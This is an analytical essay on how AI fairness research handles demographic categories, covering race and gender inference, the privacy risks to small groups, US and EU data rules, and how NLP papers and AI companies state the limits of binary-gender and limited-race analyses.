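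Good cues for race are also hard to find. Vedula and colleagues had to drop race because people didn't agree enough on what any of the proposed cues meant, including blue eyes for White people. Any cue represents only part of a group. Praying five times a day describes observant Muslims, and wearing a *janeu* describes Brahmins who follow the custom.

A company selling a résumé screener in India should test for caste bias before it refines a list of Black and White names. A company that has already tested those names in the US will probably learn more from varying dialect, colleges and community organisations than from adding more names. It should still add Native American and Middle Eastern applicants, because even the best proxy for a Black applicant doesn't measure how the system treats those groups.

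## Whether recording more identities protects people or exposes them

A test with invented applicants exposes nobody, but it can't show how a system treats its actual users. To find that out, a company needs to know which of its users are trans, Native American or Middle Eastern. Recording this can hurt those users if someone leaks the record, a government demands it, or the company uses it for something else. The conflict between checking for unfair treatment and protecting privacy is worst for small groups, because existing data often omit them and their members are easy to identify.

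Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) take both sides of this dilemma seriously in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US public health agency asked for the race of everyone who received treatment for symptoms, but state and local authorities often left it out. Until the data improved, these gaps largely hid the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latinx people. Companies that lack identity data tend to discover discrimination only after someone complains. Amazon, for example, scrapped a résumé screener that marked applicants down for belonging to organisations such as "Women Who Code".

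### How a record can harm people

Anyone who sees a record of someone's identity can use it to discriminate against them. In the worst cases, a state does this, as when US authorities detain and deport people because of their immigration status. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that authorities can often guess this status from a person's country of birth, language or contacts, so leaving it out of a database isn't enough to protect people. Similarly, a company that never asks who is trans may still have an old name and a new one on the same account, which could reveal that the person is trans.

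Deleting names doesn't always protect people. If a staff survey lists department and gender, and a department of 40 has one non-binary member, colleagues who read the file and know that person's gender can tell which answers are theirs.

Organisations also find new uses for old data. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, to help choose programmes for them. In March 2020 the government told the Bureau of Prisons to use the tool to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. This may well have helped some prisoners, but the data had been collected for other purposes.

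People who expect their identities to be exposed will hide them. After users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer of them disclosed it. Hiding also makes the measurements inaccurate. Suppose a chatbot misgenders 20% of the non-binary users who trust the company and 60% of an equally large group who don't. If only the first group answers the survey, the company will report 20%, when the true rate is 40%.

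Individual consent doesn't fully protect people, because one person's data can expose another. If a thousand users tell a company they are trans, the company can train software to recognise other trans users who chose not to tell it. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of US immigration authorities, who bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants.

Their last worry is that whoever holds the data gets to decide what "fair" means. Insurers used statistics about demographic groups to argue that it was fair to charge some groups more, since each person should pay for their own risk. A company with more detailed identity data could make more such arguments. It could also adjust its system until it scores well on the chosen measure without improving anything for the people concerned.

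### The photographs in Diversity in Faces

Buolamwini and Gebru had found that three face recognition systems, including IBM's, were much less accurate for Black women. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a data set meant to help researchers make such systems fairer. It described about a million photographs of faces by features such as skin colour, facial proportions, and apparent age and gender.

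The photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, where their owners had published them under licences that allowed reuse. In March 2019 NBC News reported that IBM had not told the photographers or their subjects that it was using the pictures. IBM offered to remove photographs if people sent links to them, but it had not published a list of the ones it used. Illinois residents later sued under the state's law on biometric data.

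A photographer's licence deals with copyright. It doesn't mean that the person in the picture, who may never have heard of Flickr, agreed to let a company measure their face. The project also put the risk on the wrong people, because including more faces from underrepresented groups exposed more members of those groups, and the same data could help build better surveillance.

Text raises the same problem, since a public post in which someone mentions being non-binary is just as easy to collect. In *Characterizing Non-binary French*, Flesch and Burnett (2025) studied such posts but shared only short extracts. They acknowledge that this makes their work much harder to reproduce.

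### Asking people

Asking people about their identities gives them the most control over what others know about them, and probably gives the most accurate labels. Andrus and Villeneuve add that many people won't answer unless they support the purpose or get something in return, and that customers may be suspicious of the question. Companies also worry about privacy law, and about being liable if they find discrimination and have no plan to fix it.

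A company can invite a few hundred people to a separate study rather than ask everyone about their identities. It can store the answers apart from people's accounts and delete the answers when the study ends. Andrus and Villeneuve want companies that keep such data for longer to report back on how they used it, ask people again whether they still agree, and let them change their answers.

### Inferring race

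Companies that don't want to ask often guess. The usual US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname with their address. It calculates

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and a neighbourhood contains 0.02% of the country's Black people and 0.005% of its White people. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 for Black people and 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003 for White people. Someone with that surname in that neighbourhood therefore has a 0.008 / 0.011, or 73%, chance of being Black. The method assumes that, within each race, surname is unrelated to where people live.

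BISG can't identify a group that the census figures don't list. Andrus and Villeneuve mention efforts to separate Asian American and Pacific Islander populations in health and education data. BISG can't support those efforts because it puts all these populations in one category. Text-based methods have had similar gaps. *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics* (Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that existing data sets for inferring race were small, inaccurate or missing one of the four largest US groups.

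Errors about individuals don't necessarily ruin a comparison of groups. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applications from White people and 400 of 1,000 from Black people. The table shows what an auditor would measure under each of two kinds of error.

| How the auditor assigns race | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
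| Inference that mislabels a random 20% of each group | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| Inference that recognises Black applicants only in segregated neighbourhoods | 57% | 30% | 27 points |

The last row assumes that half the Black applicants live in segregated neighbourhoods and that the lender approves 30% of them and 50% of the other half, whom the method counts as White. In both rows the auditor learns which group does worse, but underestimates the gap in one and overestimates it in the other.

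*Imperfect Inferences*, a 2022 study by Rieke, Hsu and colleagues for Upturn, a US organisation that studies technology and justice, tested methods of inferring race. It used data from Uber riders who had stated their race and agreed to let researchers use it. Every method made significant errors about individuals, but the methods reliably showed the direction of the disparities in the data. Inferring race is therefore a reasonable way to check whether one large group fares worse than another, but a bad basis for any decision about a person or any claim about exactly how large a gap is.

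Adding more information about each person may not solve the problem. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) found in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* that it can affect accuracy differently for majority and minority groups. It also requires the company to collect more information about everyone.

### Why inference misses non-binary people

Software that infers gender from text will misclassify every non-binary person if its only labels are "woman" and "man". The same is true of the name-guessing software that Gautam and colleagues reviewed. The usual accuracy figures won't show these errors, because the labels used to check the software contain the same errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people are non-binary and the people labelling the data counted them all as women or men. Software that reproduces all 1,000 labels will score 100% even though it misclassifies all ten non-binary people.

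According to Flesch and Burnett, researchers often get their "true" gender labels by having someone look at a profile picture, a name or a short description. Flesch and Burnett ask how anyone could decide from these that a person is *not* non-binary.

French looks like the best language for recording more gender identities, because writers often have to mark their own gender. "I went" is *je suis allé* for a man and *je suis allée* for a woman. Some non-binary people combine the two forms, as in *content.e* ("happy"). Flesch and Burnett collected posts by people who had said they were non-binary and examined what followed "I am", "I was" and similar phrases. They found usable expressions from 137 authors.

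Only 24 of the 137 people ever used a non-binary form, so software that looked for these forms would miss the other 113, or 82%. Masculine forms were five times as common as feminine ones, so software with two labels would probably count many of these authors as men. Most of the non-binary forms came from a single forum, and software tuned on that forum would do much worse elsewhere.

Switching between feminine and masculine expressions is another possible clue that an author is non-binary. Among authors with enough expressions to compare, 5 of 23 non-binary people switched a lot, as did 2 of 19 women and 2 of 38 men. These samples are tiny, and even a real difference may be useless for identifying people. Suppose the same rates held among 10,000 authors, of whom 100 were non-binary and the rest were equally divided between women and men. Software that flagged everyone who switched a lot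 would flag about 800 people, of whom only 22 would be non-binary.

Flesch and Burnett suggest combining grammar with people's own statements, checking samples by hand and adding an "unknown" category, which would prevent some mistakes. But they warn that, where governments pursue policies against trans or non-binary people, the software could help identify and persecute them. Better accuracy would increase that danger, and Keyes's objection to deciding someone's gender without asking would still apply.

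Software that recognizes only two genders makes mistakes about other people too. Flesch and Burnett cite a 2021 survey of 109 Twitter users in which 19% reported that Twitter's software had inferred their gender incorrectly. A volunteer survey of that size can't establish the overall error rate.

### Testing with invented people

Researchers can give an invented person any identity, including one too rare or too dangerous to record for real people. They know the correct answer because they wrote it, and a leak would not expose any real person. Invented people are the obvious place to start when testing a résumé screener or a chatbot.

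Testing with invented applicants can't entirely replace data about real users. An invented non-binary applicant behaves as the researcher imagines, so the test will miss problems nobody thought of, such as an identity check that rejects people who have changed their names. It also can't show how many people a problem affects. Interviews can fill part of the gap without a database. Andrus and Villeneuve cite research that identified disparities using small-scale data and qualitative methods, and a proposal to study queer people's experiences of a service instead of trying to label them more accurately.

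### How privacy protections affect small groups

When a study needs real identities, technical methods can reduce the risk, but they often disadvantage the smallest groups. For example, *k*-anonymity requires each combination of details in a data set to apply to at least *k* people. If *k* is 5 and a department has three non-binary employees, the analyst has to merge them with another group, which makes them safer but means the results no longer show them separately.

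Another is differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about whether a particular person is in the data. Analysts usually achieve it by adding random noise to the results. For a simple count, a common form of noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.5, that is about 2.8.

In the earlier example, the system makes errors for 50 of 495 women and 6 of 10 non-binary users. Noise of 2.8 errors changes the women's error rate by about 0.6 percentage points and the non-binary users' rate by 28 points. The women's rate is still usable, but the non-binary users' rate could easily come out as 30% or 90% instead of 60%. A company can reduce this distortion by accepting less privacy or recruiting more non-binary participants.

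Encryption can keep the identities secret without adding noise. One version splits a person's answer, say 1 for "non-binary" and 0 for anything else, into two random-looking numbers, such as 412 and −411, and sends each to a different organisation. Neither number reveals anything alone. Each organisation adds up the numbers it received, and the sum of the two totals is the number of non-binary people. But a correct result can still expose someone. If only one non-binary person took part, the average score for non-binary people is that person's score.

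Andrus and Villeneuve object that these methods protect people from identification but give them no say over which categories a company uses or what it does with the results. They favour data cooperatives, in which people pool their data and govern it together, and data trusts, in which an independent trustee looks after it. They cite Indigenous nations that ran their own data collection and rejected "blood quantum", an outside rule that defines membership by share of ancestry.

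Andrus and Villeneuve acknowledge that these arrangements have weaknesses. People who need money may give up more of their privacy than others, and data from members can still expose people who chose not to join. A company that faces no outside pressure has little reason to cooperate. Still, a trust would improve on records kept by a personnel department, because it could let researchers test a system without giving the company a list of its trans users.

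### The US standards on race

OMB's 2024 revision of the federal standards merged the questions on race and Hispanic origin and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) explains that many Hispanic and Middle Eastern people had been ticking "some other race". The old data also make a group's size hard to estimate. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian et al., 2026) gives a range of 3.1 to 5.2 million for 2024, depending on whether people are counted by ancestry, race or other characteristics.

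The revised standards are still in effect, but agencies are slow to apply them. OMB (2026) has given the large agencies until March 28, 2027 to submit their plans, which were originally due in September 2025. The deadline for changing the data collections has moved from March to September 2029, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. In May 2026 the Census Bureau announced that the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, would keep using the 1997 standards.

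The bureau has gone further in its plans for the 2030 census. In September it proposed a rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), arguing that the count should be "colorblind" and that race is an immaterial characteristic. The rule was still a proposal in early December. Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* warns that Native American rights and funding would suffer.

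The standards bind federal agencies, so researchers outside government can use the seven groups or any others, but they may lose a basis for comparing their results. Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) says that the standards exist to make federal data sets comparable, but for several years some data sets will have a Middle Eastern category and others won't. If the census stops asking about race, the figures behind BISG will also become less reliable. Companies that guess people's race would then guess less accurately, which would not protect anyone.

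### The US order on sex

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism* (2025). It defines everyone as male or female from conception, based on whether they belong to the sex that produces the small or the large reproductive cell. Federal forms that ask for a person's sex may offer only those two answers and may not ask about gender identity. This rules out even the separate question about being trans that Sullivan's review allows.

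About 360 federal data collections have since dropped at least one question or other item on sexual orientation or gender identity, according to the Williams Institute's *Hundreds of federal surveys remove questions about sexual orientation and gender identity*. The institute's report, *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections*, found that at least 60 of them also removed items on sexual orientation, which the order didn't explicitly require. Agencies described 83% of the changes as "non-substantive", and very few of them went through formal public comment.

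KFF's *Trump Administration Actions to Curb Data Collection* reports that the affected surveys include the National Health Interview Survey and the National Crime Victimization Survey. In 23 data collections, agencies removed these identities from questions about the motive for a biased act, so someone attacked for being trans can no longer report that reason there.

The order doesn't stop a university or company from using its own money to ask people about gender identity or to test a chatbot with the pronoun *xe*. Federal funding for this work is less certain, because the order forbids using federal money to "promote gender ideology", which it defines to include the idea of a spectrum of genders, and requires agencies to review their grants. It doesn't specify whether measuring how software treats non-binary people counts as promotion, so applicants can't rely on an agency to decide that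 it doesn't.

Removing the questions offers some protection, because a government can't misuse answers it never collected, and some trans people may now find that a relief. But the order's stated purpose is to defend women's rights and freedom of conscience, not to protect trans people's privacy, and it leaves older records and indirect clues in place. It also removes the figures that could show whether trans people are worse off.

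### EU rules on sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats some personal data as especially sensitive. Its list, which the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* page reproduces, includes racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

The AI Act of 2024 added an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers (roughly, developers) of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the exception, from July 27, 2026, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The maker of an ordinary chatbot can now rely on the exception if the possible bias is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to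 illegal discrimination.

The processing must be strictly necessary, and an organisation must meet six conditions:

- It can't do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It doesn't let other parties have the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
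- It records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data wouldn't do.

The first condition in effect requires companies to test with data about invented people before using real people's identity data. That is sensible for checking a chatbot's pronouns, where synthetic tests work well, and it still allows real data where they don't. The amendment does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias, so a company that would rather not know can continue without checking.

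The GDPR's list of sensitive data includes ethnic origin but not gender identity. A record that someone is trans may still count as sensitive, for example if it reveals something about their health. Otherwise a company can collect it under the ordinary rules for personal data, which makes an audit easier but protects the person less than the rules for ethnic origin do.

The ban on sharing reduces the risk of leaks, but it also prevents a company that relies on this exception from giving the sensitive records to a university that wants to check its results. After the records are deleted, nobody can repeat the analysis. An independent team would have to recruit its own participants with their consent, or test the system with fictional people.

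## How authors state these limits

In a limitation statement, authors say what their study leaves out. These statements are now common in research on gender bias, where they are often a sentence or two long and sometimes appear in a footnote. In early fairness research on race, most authors gave no reason for their categories.

### How many papers mention the limit

About a fifth of the papers in Devinney and colleagues' 2020 sample acknowledged that gender is not binary but didn't change their methods to match. That share was about a third in the 2021 sample. Ghosh and Wilson later found that 114 of the 138 papers (83%) that used only binary gender named this as a limitation.

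The rise from a fifth to a third isn't clear evidence of a rapid change of habit. With samples of 126 and 50 papers, a difference of up to about 15 points could be chance, and this one is about 13. The two figures also measure different things. Devinney and colleagues measured the share of all the papers they read that acknowledged other genders. Ghosh and Wilson looked only at papers with a binary focus and measured how many named that focus as a limitation. An author can write "our data had only two genders" as a limitation without mentioning that more exist.

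The two reviews are also hard to reconcile where they overlap. Ghosh and Wilson's sample goes back to 2014, and only 24 of their binary papers failed to mention the limit. If one in five binary papers from before 2020 had mentioned it, the sample could contain at most 30 binary papers from that period. But at least about 60 of the 189 papers are from before 2020, and about 44 of those would be binary if gender and binary gender were as common among them as in the whole sample. The reviews probably applied different standards or drew on quite different papers.

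About half the papers in both the 2020 and 2021 samples (62 of 126 and 24 of 50) never clearly defined gender. Clear definitions therefore did not become noticeably more common, even if acknowledgements did.

For race, Abdu and colleagues found that only 13 of 60 papers gave any reason for their category scheme. Among the 24 papers that named specific groups, nine did. Some authors may have explained their scheme in supplementary material, which the review didn't cover. Authors can also give a reason for a scheme without admitting that it leaves people out, so these figures can't show whether authors who study race are more or less candid than those who study gender.

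### When conferences began to require a limitations section

EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), made a limitations section compulsory in 2022, according to ACL's *Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing EMNLP 2022*. The organisers' report in ACL's *2022Q3 Reports* (2022) lists the requirement among that year's innovations.

The association's main conference followed in 2023. Its call for papers, ACL's *Main Conference* (2022), warned that papers without the section would be rejected without review. The section came after the conclusion and didn't count towards the page limit, so authors couldn't give lack of space as a reason for omitting it. ACL also told reviewers not to penalise authors for thinking seriously about their limitations. ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing system, still rejects papers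 that lack the section.

The rule could explain much of the difference between the reviews. Devinney and colleagues collected all their papers before it existed. The three statements that Ghosh and Wilson quote as examples of a limitation to binary gender date from 2023 or 2024, when many authors had to write something under that heading. But three examples don't show how common such statements were each year, and some of the papers came from venues outside the association.

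None of these rules requires authors to discuss which people a study leaves out, but the 2023 call gives a useful example of a poor statement. Saying only that the results are for English is probably not enough. It is much better to say that the method works mostly for languages "with limited morphology", meaning languages whose words change form relatively little. This identifies the property of English that matters, so a reader can guess how the method would do in Finnish. Saying only that a study considered binary gender has the same weakness as saying only that it considered English.

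Authors also fill in a checklist about their data, its limitations and the possible effects of their work. According to the 2023 call, reviewers and future readers would be able to see the answers. From EMNLP 2025 onwards, the conferences must publish the checklist as an appendix to each accepted paper (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Misleading answers can get a paper rejected.

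### The reasons authors give

Authors who explain their use of a binary scheme tend to point to their data, their method or earlier work, or to leave a broader scheme to future work. The examples in the table come from papers that Devinney and colleagues quote.

| Reason | Example | Does it explain the choice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Only "binary gender statistics" were available | Yes, if the study needed those statistics |
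| Method | The method relied on *he* and *she*, couldn't easily handle singular *they*, and the data had too few examples of *ze* | Yes, and it shows what the authors looked for |
| Earlier work | "we follow the literature and address only binary gender" | It gives the source of the choice, but no reason why it suits this study |
| Future work | Non-binary genders "should be considered in future work" | No |

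Ghosh and Wilson found that authors often blamed the data. This could mean that nobody has collected data on non-binary people for the task, or that somebody has and the authors chose a benchmark without them. In one of the quoted statements, Jeyaraj and Delany cite "practical reasons and existing lack of datasets". Luo and Glass cite the limits of existing benchmarks. Neither statement makes clear whether the authors looked for alternatives.

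Devinney and colleagues warn that vague references to "technical limitations" can give the impression that nobody tried. They contrast such papers with work by Yeo and Chen and by Vig and colleagues, who ran experiments with singular *they*. Both teams found complications, including that models tended to process the word as a plural, so they couldn't analyse the results in the same way as those for *he* and *she*. A limitation statement based on a failed attempt is far more useful to the next researcher than one based on a guess that an attempt would fail.

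Researchers who choose categories to match earlier work can keep those categories in use indefinitely. Dayanık and Padó used two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets" and added that this was not a rejection of non-binary gender. Devinney and colleagues answer that it remains a clear rejection, whatever the reason. That seems too harsh about what Dayanık and Padó believed but fair about the result, since their study adds to the binary work that later researchers may try to match.

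Promises about future work are the weakest way to acknowledge these limits, and sometimes the rest of the paper contradicts them. Sun and colleagues recommended that future work consider non-binary genders, but defined gender bias as a preference for "one gender over the other", which leaves no place for a third. Another paper went further by stating that its own authors planned to add several named genders.

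The 13 papers on race that gave a reason cited similar ones, and some cited several. Five said that the categories were relevant to the setting, four cited available data, four cited technical constraints, four cited earlier research and three appealed to scientific virtues such as consistency. Friedler and colleagues, for example, used "White" and "not White" because some of the algorithms they compared could handle only two groups. Dwork and colleagues had no data on sensitive attributes such as race, so they used the first yes-or-no feature in their data as a substitute. Their explanation makes it clear that the experiment can't reveal anything about a real racial group.

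Abdu and colleagues also show how the reason for using a category can lose its connection to the original problem. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type on a six-point scale from dermatology. One of their reasons was that default camera settings suit lighter skin, which links the category to a way the software could fail. Yang and colleagues later used skin colour in place of race, partly because earlier work had done so. Abdu and colleagues want every paper to explain why its categories are relevant in its own setting. This is a good standard because the other kinds of reason mostly describe what was convenient.

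### Three statements from 2026

Even a clear and accurate reason may cover only part of a study. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four versions of the open model OLMo 3, from the base model to the fully trained one, write 19,200 stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompt gave the worker's gender in half the stories and left the model to choose it in the other half. The researchers used two genders because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does so in its figures on the share of women in each occupation, but they compared those figures only with the genders the model chose.

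Their limitation statement is better than most. They state that the study doesn't measure how models represent non-binary people, neopronouns or gender-neutral identities, and they call for benchmarks that don't rely on binary official categories. Stańczak had co-written the 2021 survey that found the same gap across the field, so unfamiliarity with the problem can't explain the omission.

Only half the design relied on labour statistics. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, Gadhia and colleagues needed no employment figures, because they compared the stories with each other on measures such as how positive they were and how much their content varied. Adding a non-binary worker for each occupation and level of education would have required 30 more profiles and, at the same number of stories per profile, 4,800 more stories.

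The binary scheme also affects one of their main results. When the model had to choose a gender, software labelled each story "male", "female" or "none", and the researchers excluded the "none" stories from the analysis of the model's choices. They found that the odds that a story was about a woman rather than a man were 3.14 times as high in the fully trained model as in the base model. But these odds can rise without any increase in stories about women. For example, if a base model writes 40 stories about women, 50 about men and 10 with no clear gender, and further training changes these numbers to 40, 20 and 40, the odds rise from 0.8 to 2 because stories with no clear gender have replaced stories about men.

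Nothing suggests that this happened in OLMo 3, but readers can't rule it out without the number of excluded stories at each stage. Gadhia and colleagues explain in their methods that the odds apply only to stories labelled male or female, but their limitation statement doesn't mention the excluded stories. Those stories aren't necessarily about non-binary people, since the software labelled 4% of stories "none" even when the prompt had stated that the worker was a man or a woman.

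Few authors admit that their own design does harm, rather than just being incomplete. Veloso and Schütze (2026) do so in *GKnow*, where they acknowledge that their focus on two genders contributes to "the erasure of non-binary identities". They studied whether researchers can remove the parts of a model that produce gender stereotypes, such as "nurse" leading to *she*, without damaging its knowledge that "woman" goes with *she*. In the two models they tested, the same parts did both to a large extent.

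They give two reasons. The first is again precedent, since most related work treats gender as binary. The second is that the models they used rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns. This is a reasonable point about method, because it is hard to find the parts of a model that produce a word if the model almost never produces it. As a general rule, though, it would excuse researchers from studying any group that already rarely appears in model output.

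The statement also leaves out a connection with the results. Veloso and Schütze recorded how likely the models were to answer with *they* or "person". When they switched off the 50 neurons most involved in stereotyped predictions in Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of a neutral answer to stereotyped prompts rose from 3% to 29%. Their benchmark can therefore detect a shift towards neutral language, but the expected answer is always feminine or masculine, even when the prompt gives only a first name. For example, the benchmark treats *she* as the factually correct continuation of "Mary is nice, isn't". A model that switches to *they* appears to have lost factual knowledge, although some people called Mary use *they*. Veloso and Schütze concede that inferring gender from a name can be inaccurate and say that they followed current practice. A limitation statement should mention how this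 affects their warning about lost knowledge, although the effect is probably small because the factual prompts also include words like "sister".

The admission that the study treats gender as binary appears under "Ethical Considerations", an optional section at these conferences. The compulsory limitations section covers the English language, the small size of the models and other forms of bias, but not gender categories, so someone who reads only that section won't learn that the study is binary.

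Farsi, Bali and colleagues (2026), in *Symphony of Bias*, included non-binary people in one score and left them out of another. They asked ten models to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a man, a woman or a non-binary person was playing each of 22 instruments. They then converted the ratings into shares that add up to 1. The association score for each gender is its share minus one third, so zero means no lean toward or away from that gender. The alignment score uses only the shares for women and men. It is the share of the gender that fits the stereotype minus the share of the other. For the harp, which people associate with women, that is the woman's share minus the man's.

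| Ratings for the harp (woman, man, non-binary person) | Alignment score | Association score for non-binary people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 3, 2 | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| 4, 2, 4 | 0.20 | +0.07 |

In these invented cases, one model assigns a low probability to a harpist being non-binary and the other assigns the same probability to a harpist being non-binary as to one being a woman, but both models get the same alignment score. The study's best-known figure, that about 92% of results fit common stereotypes, is based on this score. The abstract introduces all three genders shortly before giving the figure, so a reader could easily assume that it covers all three.

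Farsi and colleagues explain their binary score by noting that no earlier studies had established which instruments people associate with non-binary musicians. This is a sensible reason, since a score for agreement with a stereotype needs a stereotype. But the earlier studies were also incomplete or outdated for women and men, and Farsi and colleagues filled that gap with their own survey of 47 people, which also asked about non-binary musicians. If the participants consistently associated non-binary people with an instrument, the score could have included that association. If they didn't, that would justify the binary score better than the absence of earlier research does.

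### What AI companies report

Limitation statements matter more when a company tests its own product, because the result may reassure customers. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI examined whether ChatGPT answers the same request differently when the user's name changes. They found no difference in overall quality between groups, and fewer than 1% of the differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

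OpenAI stated that its study dealt mainly with English, with names that suggest a woman or a man in the US, and with four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White), so readers can tell that the reassuring result doesn't cover non-binary, Native American or Middle Eastern users. The focus on names explains some of these gaps, but ChatGPT can also remember other things that users mention about themselves. OpenAI could have used the same method to compare users who had said they were non-binary with users who had stated another gender.

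System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, can be less informative about groups. In 2025, both Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported results on BBQ. BBQ covers more identities than a study of names, but an overall score can hide bias against any one of them, as the neutral average did in the Dutch test. Without a list of groups, a reader would also have to know BBQ well to realise that a good score doesn't cover caste. Both models have since been replaced, and newer cards may give more detail.

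### Whether the statements help

A good limitation statement keeps a careful reader from applying a result too broadly. It also shows others the gaps in the research. Ghosh and Wilson could count the 114 papers only because those papers mentioned the limit. If dozens of papers mention the same missing data set, somebody may decide to build it.

Stating a limit in the limitations section works only if the rest of the paper is consistent with it. People often read and cite an abstract without looking at the last page. If a study compared only women and men, an abstract that reports "no gender bias" will mislead many of these readers, even if the limitations section states the limit. The abstract can avoid this by reporting "no difference between women and men" instead.

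The more serious worry is that authors state the limit instead of addressing it. An author who writes "we considered only binary gender" has satisfied the conference and perhaps the reviewer, and can write the same sentence next year. The 114 papers are consistent with this but don't prove it, because authors who had no suitable data would have written the same thing.

The same review found a similar problem with definitions of "bias". In 2020, Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to define what they meant by the term. Other researchers had cited their paper more than 1,400 times by early 2025, yet 155 of the 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson read didn't define "bias". Most of those 155 had appeared within the previous five years. Only three papers referred to the request when defining the term.

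A fairer test would compare similar papers from before and after 2022. If the share with a limitation statement rose sharply while the share using only two genders stayed the same, the rule mostly changed what authors write. Another test would count how many authors who promised to include more genders later did so.

The instruction not to penalise authors for admitting limits is sensible, since they would otherwise hide them. But a reviewer can welcome the admission and still ask whether the missing test would have been easy to run. It may not have been for a study that needed official statistics. If a template test could have run the same sentences with *they*, the reviewer should ask for the extra runs.

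### Larson's guidelines and the bias statement

Some proposals ask authors to think about categories before they collect any data. Devinney and colleagues cite four guidelines by Larson for using gender as a variable in language research:

1. Make the theory of gender explicit.
2. Avoid using gender unless it is necessary.
3. Make explicit how people are assigned to categories.
4. Respect persons.

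Larson, writing about the gender of people who produce texts, recommends relying on what they say about themselves wherever possible. This isn't always easy, because the options on a form may not fit someone and many platforms don't require users to give a gender. When researchers can't ask, their procedure for assigning gender should be clear, repeatable and respectful. Software that guesses gender from first names can meet the third guideline, since anyone can rerun it and get the same labels. Devinney and colleagues think it fails the fourth because it overrides what people know about themselves.

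The second guideline hardly restricts research on gender bias, which has to use gender. The first is the most useful for this research, and Devinney and colleagues would extend it to every study of gender bias. A researcher who has to define "women" will soon notice if a list of "female" words includes a term that doesn't apply to trans women, such as "ovarian cancer".

The Second Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing, held in 2020, required every submission to include a bias statement explaining which harms the research was about and whom they affected. Reviewers from the humanities and social sciences assessed these statements. Devinney and colleagues single out a paper by Falenska and Çetinoğlu, who described how the bias they studied harms people, explained exactly why they had limited themselves to two genders, and returned to the question of non-binary people throughout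 the paper.

A bias statement is more demanding than a limitations section because authors must explain the purpose of their study. If they write that mistranslated pronouns harm people by misgendering them, a reviewer can point out that non-binary people face the same harm and ask why the study leaves them out. It would be hard to find enough specialist reviewers for a large conference, though, since EMNLP 2022 alone received over 4,300 direct submissions. Devinney and colleagues doubt that a statement does much good if it is just a box to tick at submission. They want researchers to define gender at the start and keep checking whether their data match the definition.

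### Rewriting a vague statement

Suppose a team tests a résumé screener with 200 résumés, each under a woman's name and a man's name, and finds no difference in scores. Its limitation statement reads: "Due to a lack of data, we considered only binary gender." A better version would be:

> We compared women's and men's first names. Our results do not cover non-binary applicants, and they cannot show whether the screener treats trans women and men differently from other women and men, because a first name does not indicate whether someone is trans. We used names to compare our results with earlier audits. Our finding of equal scores applies only to applicants whose names suggest a woman or a man and who do not mention being trans or non-binary. To include non-binary applicants, we would need a third version of each résumé that states the applicant's gender, for example through membership of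 a professional network, and we would need to check that the screener recognizes it. The third version would add 200 résumés to the test.

The new version states who is missing, why, which conclusion is affected and what it would take to include them. It also omits the incorrect claim about a lack of data, since the team wrote the applications itself. The last sentence is uncomfortable to write because 200 more résumés is not many. If the team drafts the statement before running the experiment, it may decide to add those résumés.

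The same approach works for race. Instead of writing "We considered only Black and White applicants", a team could explain that its audit omits Native American applicants because many have names that don't signal their identity, so its conclusion about racial bias covers only Black and White names. The team could add that including Native American applicants would require another signal, such as a tribal college. A screener might mark down that college for reasons unrelated to race, so the team should also mention the need to compare it with a similar college that isn't tribal.
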